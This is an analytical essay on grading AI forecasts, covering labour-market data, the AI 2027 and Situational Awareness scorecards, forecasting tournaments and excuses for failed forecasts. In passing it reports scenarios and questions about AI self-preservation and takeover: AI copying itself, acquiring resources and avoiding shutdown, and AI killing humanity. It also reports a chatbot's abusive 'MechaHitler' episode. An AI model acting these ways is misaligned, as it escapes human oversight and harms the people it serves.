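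The Census Bureau's survey of business AI use helps show how far the harm could have spread. It found that 25.0% of American workplaces used AI and 28.2% expected to within six months. A workplace that doesn't use AI has had little chance to replace workers with it. But the survey weights every workplace equally, and large employers are more likely to use AI, so more than a quarter of workers may be affected. Most firms that use AI apply it to only one or two functions. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, so comparing figures from before and after that change doesn't directly measure growth in AI use.

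Even wide use of AI may not lead to layoffs while the economy is healthy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. If they do so again, the years before the next recession will be a weak test of Amodei's forecast. A recession would test it better but make the cause harder to identify, because unemployment would rise among all kinds of workers. Massenkoff and McCrory would not attribute a rise to AI if it was similar across groups of workers.

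### One forecast, several verdicts

| Measure | Latest result | Delay | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total unemployment | 4.0% in November 2026 | days | no mass unemployment |
| Unemployment of recent graduates | 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years | months | real difficulty, with an uncertain cause |
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations | 19% behind in June 2026 | about six weeks | harm to newcomers, perhaps from AI |
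| Employment in coding-heavy occupations, all ages | still growing, but more slowly | six months or more for official counts | little harm so far |

Amodei's forecast was about both total unemployment and junior office jobs, so the first and third rows are the most relevant to it. Neither is close to the level he described, though sceptics can accurately cite the first row and people who are worried can accurately cite the third. The second row is easy to misuse because it includes graduates of every subject, even those whose work AI hardly affects.

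The Stanford review reports that employment of young software developers and customer service representatives fell after 2022, while employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. A count of all software developers would hide the decline among the young ones.

In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the American labour market. Fortune concluded in an article on his essay that the data undermined the "magnitude and timeline" of Amodei's original scenario. McCrory's statement was about the present, and the evidence supports it. Fortune's conclusion was premature, because the period covered by Amodei's prediction had begun less than two months earlier and the latest unemployment figure was for June.

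### The case for slow diffusion

Low unemployment is also what people should expect if AI changes the economy slowly. The best-known case for this view comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about their work, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." They argue that once a better model exists, somebody still has to turn it into a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work, which they do at much the same pace however fast the models improve.

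Personal computers are a precedent for a delayed effect. Firms bought many in the 1980s, but the economic returns did not show up clearly until the late 1990s, because companies first had to buy software, retrain their staff and reorganise. McCrory gives another reason for delay in the case of AI, since Claude can't yet do all the tasks of any occupation on the government's list.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, test their view on a demanding case, since software engineering is the profession in which AI is most capable and engineers have adopted it exceptionally fast. If firms replaced a profession as soon as AI became good enough, software engineers should be among the first to lose their jobs. Yet online job postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026. This is good evidence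 against a sudden collapse of the profession, but weaker evidence against Amodei's worry about junior employees, because the payroll data show losses among young developers.

The sceptical forecast also needs a date, because "won't" doesn't specify a period. Nor does the slides' summary of AI's effect on labour, that everything will change "yet mostly stay the same". The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "alarmed" camp that expects AI to replace a large part of office work over roughly a decade, and a "patient" camp, including Narayanan and Kapoor, that expects gradual change over several decades or longer. Both camps could expect most office workers to have jobs in December 2026, so low unemployment then would be weak evidence for one view over the other.

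Ten years without large job losses would count heavily against the forecast of rapid disruption, but Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change could go untested for decades. A rapid loss of office jobs before 2030 would refute their forecast at once. They could make it easier to score by predicting, for instance, that the United States will have at least 90% as many software developers at the end of 2030 as it had in 2025. They would also need to say by what year they expect AI's larger effects, so that readers could distinguish slow change from no change.

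McCrory has partly done this. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote in July 2026, "at least not because of AI." His forecast can be scored in July 2027, but he gives no number for "noticeably". He could use the one-point difference between exposed and other workers that his study can detect.

### Could the data have shown it yet?

Anyone who wants to call a slow harm absent should first fix the measure, the baseline trend, the smallest effect worth detecting and the reporting delay. They can then work out when the data could first show that effect:

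Earliest useful date = start of the harm + time it takes to grow to a detectable size + reporting delay

As of June 2026, Goldman estimated that AI's net effect was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. If this loss began in January 2026, fell entirely on the most exposed quarter of workers, and left everyone affected unemployed, it would take about 39 months to raise that group's unemployment rate by one percentage point. A quarter of the labour force is about 42.5 million people, so a one-point rise would require 425,000 lost jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison therefore could not be expected to show the effect before about April 2029, and it would actually take longer because many of those people would find other work.

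Monthly payroll figures would not reveal it either. In December the government revised its job totals for September and October down by a combined 78,000, more than three times the loss that Goldman's estimate implies for those two months.

A larger survey would help, but the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. ARI's *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025) noted that the government last enlarged the household survey behind the unemployment rate in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000. That would have narrowed the margin of error by about 9%, and response rates have since fallen. Small groups are a bigger problem, because an estimate for a group making up a twentieth of the sample has a margin of error about four and a half times as wide as one for the whole sample. This is why, as Brookings observed, researchers struggle to use the survey to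 study narrow age groups by their exposure to AI, and why the payroll records are so valuable.

By this test, we can already say that AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by November 2026, because the figures would have shown it within days. But we can't rule out smaller job losses, because a loss of 11,000 jobs a month could have gone unnoticed. The evidence on young workers is an intermediate case, since the data revealed a gap but could not establish its cause.

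The delay also affects when people can finally judge Amodei's forecast. The unemployment rate for May 2030 should be available in early June 2030. Entry-level office jobs will take longer to count. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, puts the delay at four to six months for the records that link workers to employers, which don't include occupations. The main survey of occupations is annual and takes about six months to appear, and tax records take one to two years. A fair date for scoring the entry-level jobs half of the forecast would therefore be some time in 2031, although its horizon ends in 2030.

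## What do early results say about a long-range forecast?

Nobody can finish scoring Amodei's jobs forecast before 2031, and some warnings about AI run to the end of the century. People who want an answer sooner grade the parts of a forecast that have already come due and use them to judge the rest. Two long AI forecasts, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, have been graded this way several times, and the results depend heavily on the grader's method. A harder question is whether somebody who was right about two years of AI progress deserves more trust about a catastrophe decades away.

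### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario in which AI systems automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI then kills humanity. The forecasters included many dated figures so that people could check them.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It measured progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means progress is half as fast. The overall pace was 58–66%, but weighting the 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

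The gap exists because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven averaged 100% and the other eight averaged 53%. The average of all 15 would be 75%. If the grader instead grouped the predictions into five equally weighted categories, one of them computing power, the average would be about 62%. The forecasters preferred to weight by category because they were mainly unsure what a given amount of computing power would enable AI to do, not how much of it companies would buy.

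That is a good reason for the choice, which also gave them the less flattering score. But the choice greatly affects the revised forecast. The scenario places superintelligence about 32 months after publication, and dividing that time by the pace gives a rough new date.

| Method | Pace | Date for an event the scenario puts in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lower figure | 58% | November 2029 |
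| By category, higher figure | 66% | April 2029 |
| All predictions equal, mean | 75% | November 2028 |
| All predictions equal, median | 84% | June 2028 |

Changing the weights on the same 15 results can therefore move the date by 17 months, which is a reason for graders to choose the weights before they see any results.

A pace below 100% can still be as fast as the forecasters expected, or faster. They built the scenario around 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but they considered later dates more likely than not. Eli Lifland, one of the five, gave an even chance of superhuman AI programmers by 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. Anyone who held that view in April 2025 should have expected events to run at less than half the scenario's pace, so 65% was faster than his forecast implied.

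### What lies behind the average

Some of the scenario's individual predictions were well off. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated progress on this test, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%.

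The scenario's financial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October.

One forecast predicted how quickly the 80% time horizon of AI models would grow. METR estimates this horizon as the length of programming task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, beyond which an AI model's success rate falls below 80%. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' own model from April 2025, but only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. The 104% figure is the better test of their reasoning, though it is fairer to use the 66% figure when judging what they told the public.

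METR also replaced its original set of tasks with a new version. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so the same progress looks faster on the new scale. The AI Futures Project adjusted for this. Costa also found that 52 of the 71 numerical results in his sample (73%) came from METR's programme. Two forecasts that rely on METR's measurements could therefore agree because they share the same error.

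The worst grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. After publishing the scenario, the forecasters learned of a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. They lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the low grade mostly reflected this revision of the starting level, not slow growth since then. The AI Futures Project, replying to another reader, suggested that the grade was arguably too harsh. The forecasters were wrong about the starting level, but readers can't tell from the grade alone whether they were also wrong about the rate of growth.

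### The later grading

By mid-2026 the forecasters estimated in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The estimate had risen since February. AI progress may have sped up, but the forecasters had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule. They also began to estimate the speed-up from AI separately for public and internal models. To learn how much of the rise came from faster progress, somebody would have to grade the same predictions on both dates.

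In the new grading, the forecasters' biggest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a different one, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They are probably right. Still, a forecaster who replaces a measure only when the result is disappointing will raise their grade over time, so the original miss should stay on the record.

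In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power. The forecasters also acknowledged that this had not happened, since they thought they would probably have heard about it. Their prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind American ones held up better, since one measure put the gap at about four months.

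In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) later called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. His evidence for the overall pace was the forecasters' own figure of 70–90%, so it doesn't independently confirm that the pace was right. He also added a useful check on revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

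### Counting predictions instead of measuring pace

An independent tracker divided AI 2027 into 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The person who runs it reported that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track.

The percentage depends on which predictions are included in the total. Leaving out the nine that nobody could test yet raises it to 61%. Leaving out the 13 "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%, or 27 out of 31. A supporter could therefore honestly write that AI 2027 was 87% right so far, and a critic that barely half of it was holding up.

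A count also gives every prediction the same weight, regardless of its importance or difficulty. For example, the scenario describes how companies train models and write down rules for their behaviour. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was already true when the scenario came out and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one", yet it counts as much as a prediction about machines taking over research. The opening of a scenario is usually the easiest part to get right, because it is close to the present and the writer can extend existing trends.

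Even a plain prediction can be hard to grade. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots abused users without encouragement. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of Grok's behavior but not all, and the forecasters could not decide how much the incident counted against their prediction.

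The tracker's owner also noticed that the predicted advances in AI's abilities tended to happen later than forecast, while the predicted security developments tended to happen earlier. The main example of an early development was Claude Mythos's hacking skill, which arrived about a year before its date in the scenario. The overall average doesn't show this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone preparing for the risks.

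### Situational Awareness after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and argued that governments would soon treat AI as a matter of national security. Two years later, an independent scorecard graded eight of his predictions.

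| Prediction | Grade in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | on track |
| Computing power and better algorithms each contribute about a threefold gain a year | on track |
| Investment grows towards a trillion dollars | on track |
| Open models fade, and secret methods give the United States a lasting lead | wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | open |
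| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | open |
| AI research by AI causes an explosion of progress in 2027–29 | too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | too early |

The "wrong" grade depends on how one reads the essay. By mid-2026 the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were about three to six months behind the best private ones and much cheaper. On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner said only that the very best models would stay private, which was still true. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depended on it. If a rival can download a nearly equal model a few months later, keeping the best one private only delays the rival. As a general rule, the grader used the meaning a careful reader would have taken from the essay in 2024, not the one easiest to defend afterwards.

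Some readers objected that a gap of several months might be enough to keep an arms race going, and that investors evidently expected private models to hold their value. The grader agreed that "wrong" was not clear-cut but kept the grade. The scorecard lists in advance what would change each grade. For this one to change, the gap would have to widen to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

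The scorecard also shows how quickly an interim verdict can become outdated. It gave Aschenbrenner no credit for his forecast of AI revenue because the leading companies were far below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate by July, which would fulfil a forecast about the industry but not about a single company.

The grader warned that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard will favour numbers over claims about strategy that may matter more. The three successes here are about test scores, computing power and spending. The essay's most alarming predictions, about runaway progress and a decisive advantage, have no grade, so a score of "three out of four" describes only the less controversial half of the essay.

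### A "not yet" from June, checked in the autumn

In June, eighteen months before the end of 2027, the grader left the prediction about AI researchers open, on the grounds that models were strong programmers but nobody had shown one doing research by itself from beginning to end.

By autumn the reason was out of date, at least for mathematics. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize each, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize one was about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

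"Open" was still the right grade, because Aschenbrenner's prediction was about AI research. People had already posed the mathematical problems, and a proof can be checked line by line. An AI researcher also has to decide what is worth studying, spend expensive computing time on experiments, and interpret results that may be ambiguous. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does cite early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the judgement needed to pick promising experiments, on tasks with checkable answers. But Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead forecaster, estimated in the same update that AI was making programmers at AI companies about twice as fast. He expected the figure to be around 20 times by the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

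So a grader in October could keep the verdict but would need a different reason for it. A "not yet" verdict should therefore include its date and evidence, or readers will keep quoting it after the evidence has changed.

### Are accurate forecasters better judges of catastrophe?

Grading forecasts part-way is popular partly because people hope to learn whom to believe about the distant future. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this directly. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Answers to 38 of the questions were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

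Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
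| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so somebody who underestimated that would have got all four wrong. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, while averaging them to treat the results as one piece of evidence gives only about 2.5 to 1. The true figure is somewhere in between, probably closer to 2.5 to 1.

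The experts had no such advantage across all subjects. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by more than the superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which could explain why the experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

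The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates for 2100 than the least accurate quarter. Neither worriers nor sceptics can use these results to dismiss the other group as poor forecasters.

This doesn't prove that skill is useless for long-range questions. There were only thirty-eight questions, and most participants were similarly good, which makes a correlation hard to find. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events, and individual forecasters did no better on those than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Skill that cannot beat those rules over three years is a weak guide to the next 75 years. The institute will have more data in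 2030, when the next group of questions comes due.

Todd's review of forecasts from the following years found the same pattern for AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated its speed, experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He also noted that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by then. Forecasters can therefore have a good record on AI's capabilities without having one on its effects on the world, which are the subject of catastrophe warnings.

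### A test that lasted 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues studied a much longer record of forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, about nuclear weapons and national borders. They compared specialists in each subject with other well-informed forecasters and with a rule that always predicted no change. The figures are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
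|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to countries that openly acquired nuclear weapons within that time and 9% to countries that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in borders, however, had no advantage.

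Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, later measured how well the forecasters ranked the cases. For nuclear weapons, the score compares the probabilities they gave to two randomly chosen countries, one that acquired the weapons and one that did not. A score of 1 means they always gave the higher probability to the country that acquired them, and 0.5 means they were guessing. The nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five. Scores on the questions about borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

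This is probably because building a bomb has a few well-understood requirements. A state needs the technical means and a strong enough motive, and other states must fail to dissuade it. Borders, by contrast, change for many local reasons, and no specialist can know them all. If this is right, short-run accuracy is a better guide to long-run accuracy in subjects where the same causes keep operating. It is uncertain whether AI risk is such a subject. Engineers understand some of the causes of progress in AI, but nobody has observed a case of AI taking over from people.

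The study has serious weaknesses, which Tetlock and colleagues list. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and only 34 in 1997, including eleven. They had about a minute for each country. The scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so people had to round a 3% risk down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately picked slow-moving subjects that forecasters had a chance of predicting. The good results on nuclear weapons depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which count twice because forecasters judged them in both years.

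The scores also depend on events that could easily have gone differently. On average, the specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of openly acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, and it did not. The researchers rescored the forecasts as if it had, and found that the specialists would still have led.

The nuclear specialists' lead was more fragile on nuclear war. In 1997 they put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, even though their reasoning would have been the same. Warnings of AI catastrophe resemble this question much more than the one about which countries will build a bomb, because there are no past cases and a single event would reverse the ranking.

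For such questions, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(*p*) if an event with stated probability *p* happens. If a catastrophe happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who gave it 1% (0.980) from one who gave it 0.1% (0.998). The logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, so the more dismissive forecaster gets a noticeably worse score. This gives forecasters a stronger reason to think about how small a small risk is.

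The specialists' record would not have helped anyone choose between the two groups' longer-range forecasts either, because those forecasts were nearly the same. Specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 50 years at 29%, and the others put it at 30%. For 100 years, the figures were 40% and 42%.

### What would change a sceptic's mind?

AI sceptics and worriers disagree about the distant future, so researchers can ask them which earlier events would bring their views closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried AI specialists. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worrier spent 31.

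The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among worriers. The sceptics' arguments were not always the reason worriers lowered their estimates, since three of the six who did so cited growing attention to the danger from politicians and the public. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

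The researchers then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They used two measures. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate, in either direction. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates.

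One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would affect their views. Worriers said that several more years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. The gap between a typical sceptic and worrier was 22.7 percentage points. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would reduce it to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%.

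That average can hide large changes. To show how informative the better questions are, the report describes a worrier who puts the risk at 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the worrier's estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 25%, as they must, because people who expect evidence to raise their estimate should raise it already. The worrier therefore has an 80% chance of moving by less than five points and a 20% chance of cutting their estimate by three-quarters.

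The two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The worriers' best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Progress on many ordinary AI abilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy explained little of their disagreement, since both sides thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave that a 90% chance and the median worrier 88%. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

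The worriers and sceptics also disagreed about how quickly the danger would come. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Their estimates were much closer for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worriers and 30% for the sceptics. A calm 2030 is roughly what someone with the sceptics' dates should expect, but most of the danger they foresee would still lie ahead.

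The study had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed strongly, so its figures don't represent sceptics and worriers in general. The participants were also predicting their own reactions, and people may change their minds less than they say they will. The researchers wrote in a summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, that they did not know how closely the answers to different questions would be correlated. Several answers that supported the same side might reduce the disagreement more than any one of them would. The researchers also invited readers to suggest better questions, but doubted that any single question could reduce such strong disagreement by much.

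### What makes a leading indicator informative?

A leading indicator is an earlier, measurable event that should turn out differently depending on whether the long-range prediction is true. Someone choosing between two forecasters can measure its strength as evidence by the likelihood ratio, as with quiet years. If both forecasters gave an event a 70% chance, the ratio is 1, and the event favors neither of them, however dramatic it is.

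One of the tournament's questions asks whether Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (99% against 91%). A question like this can therefore be very informative if the event happens but almost uninformative if it doesn't. Tetlock and colleagues suggest looking for wider disagreements, such as an event that one side gives a 10% chance and the other 50%. The result would favour the second side by 5 to 1 if the event happened and the first by 1.8 to 1 if it didn't.

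Different probabilities are also necessary if either side hopes to persuade the other. Suppose a worrier gives a 60% chance that an AI system will pass METR's kind of test by 2030, and a sceptic gives 10%. The sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 5% after a pass and at 0.5% otherwise, so the sceptic's estimate today should be 0.95%. The worrier, who thinks a pass much more likely, expects the sceptic's estimate to average 3.2% by 2030. The difference of 2.25 points comes from a simple product:

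Expected change in the other side's estimate = (your probability of the event − theirs) × (their risk estimate if it happens − their estimate if it does not)

If both sides give the event the same probability, the first bracket is zero. The result may still change both their minds, but neither side can expect it to bring the other closer to its own view. If the other side thinks the event has no bearing on the risk, the second bracket is zero, and the result will not change that side's estimate of the risk.

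Most interim grades for AI 2027 rely on results such as programming test scores and company revenues. These can help show whether AI progress is rapid or slow, but they are weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study already expected very powerful AI this century and still put that risk near 0.1%, so they could accept that AI 2027 had been right about every benchmark and barely change their estimate. The same results should matter much more to someone who dismisses the risk because they think such AI is a long way off.

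## When is "too early to tell" an excuse?

Interim results seldom settle a long-range forecast, so the forecaster can usually ask for more time. Sceptics object that some forecasters will always ask for more. If the predicted harm doesn't appear, they can say that it is still coming, that AI systems aren't capable enough yet, that the harm went undetected, that a condition of the forecast wasn't met, or that precautions worked. If forecasters can choose among these explanations afterwards, no outcome can count against them, yet they ask governments to restrict companies based on their forecasts.

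Warnings also bring attention, donations and political influence long before anybody can test them. If people face no consequences for failed warnings, they will issue too many, so listeners have good reason to keep track of false alarms. Suppose some people are right half the time when they say a disaster is coming this year, and others are right one time in ten. A listener who starts out thinking a speaker is equally likely to be in either group should put the chance that the speaker is in the more accurate group at 36% after one false alarm and 15% after three.

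That calculation applies to people who say that a disaster will happen. But someone who gives it a 10% chance expects nine in ten such warnings to pass without a disaster, and there is a 73% chance that three in a row will. Sceptics can fairly answer that the public often doesn't hear about the 10%, and that someone who benefits from an alarming headline has little reason to correct it.

### What experts say when they are wrong

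Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) contains the best-known catalogue of excuses for failed forecasts. In the study behind it, which ran for almost 20 years, experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins's notes on the book, *Expert Political judgment*). The experts were too confident. Tetlock said in an interview that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). They therefore had about three times as many failures to explain as they had expected.

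Tetlock also checked whether the experts changed their minds. He asked some of them beforehand how likely an event was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Those answers determine how far an expert's confidence should move afterwards. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and gives an event a 90% chance if the theory is right and 30% if the rival is. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall to 36%. Experts who had been wrong tended to move less than they should have by their own estimates, and many defended the old forecast instead. Tetlock listed seven of their defences, including the three mentioned in a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm (timing, close calls and bad luck).

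| Defence | When it is fair | What record would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The condition was never met | the forecast stated the condition | the original wording, and evidence about the condition |
| Something unforeseeable got in the way | the shock really did stop the event | a list of assumptions from before the shock |
| It nearly happened | one small, specific change would have produced it | a vote count or an incident log |
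| Only the timing was off | the cause was visibly at work by the deadline | measurements moving towards the target |
| Nobody can predict such things | the forecaster had said so, and gave modest probabilities | the original probabilities |
| It was the right mistake to make | the opposite mistake would have been much worse | a comparison of both costs from before the outcome |
| An unlikely thing happened | the forecaster's probabilities are usually about right | every forecast they made, with the results |

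Experts used these defences mainly when their forecasts failed. Those whose forecasts came true were much less inclined to think that events had nearly gone the other way, though in some cases they must have. Tetlock found the habit strongest among "hedgehogs", his name for experts who explain most things with one big idea, and weaker among "foxes", who draw on many. Any of the defences can be correct, but there are seven to choose from. If each independently had a 30% chance of fitting a given failure by luck, at least one would fit 92% of the time.

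"It nearly happened" is a good defence for someone who predicted that Quebec would leave Canada, because the vote count shows that the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. Someone who says that AI nearly caused a catastrophe needs comparable evidence, such as a log of what an AI agent did and which safeguard stopped it. They should also accept near misses that count against them, including their own forecasts that only just came true.

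Some experts who had overestimated the Soviet Union said that they had made the right mistake, since underestimating it would have been worse. That can be an excellent defence of a decision, but it doesn't justify inflating a probability. The hospital that faced a 5% risk of losing $1 million was right to spend $20,000 on a backup. If its adviser had called the risk 50% to make sure that it acted, the hospital would have been willing to spend up to $500,000. Caution belongs in the decision, after somebody has given an honest probability, and a warner who also adds it to the probability counts it twice.

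### Ninety per cent of the code

AI forecasters probably need the defence "only the timing was off" more often than any other. Amodei's forecast about programming is a good test of it, because the deadline was short and what he predicted eventually happened in at least one place.

In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was speaking on 10 March 2025, so the later deadline was 10 September 2025. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure, and that as long as they did, AI would make them more productive.

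Three days later, Fore (2025) left out the hedge in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, writing that AI would be writing 90% "of all the code produced". A photo caption attributed to Amodei the prediction that AI would write all code within a year. The word "all" is a fair reading of the 90%, since he had been talking about programming in general and named no company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more careful about scope, predicting in April that AI would do maybe half of the development on one project within a year (Michigan Public, *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025).

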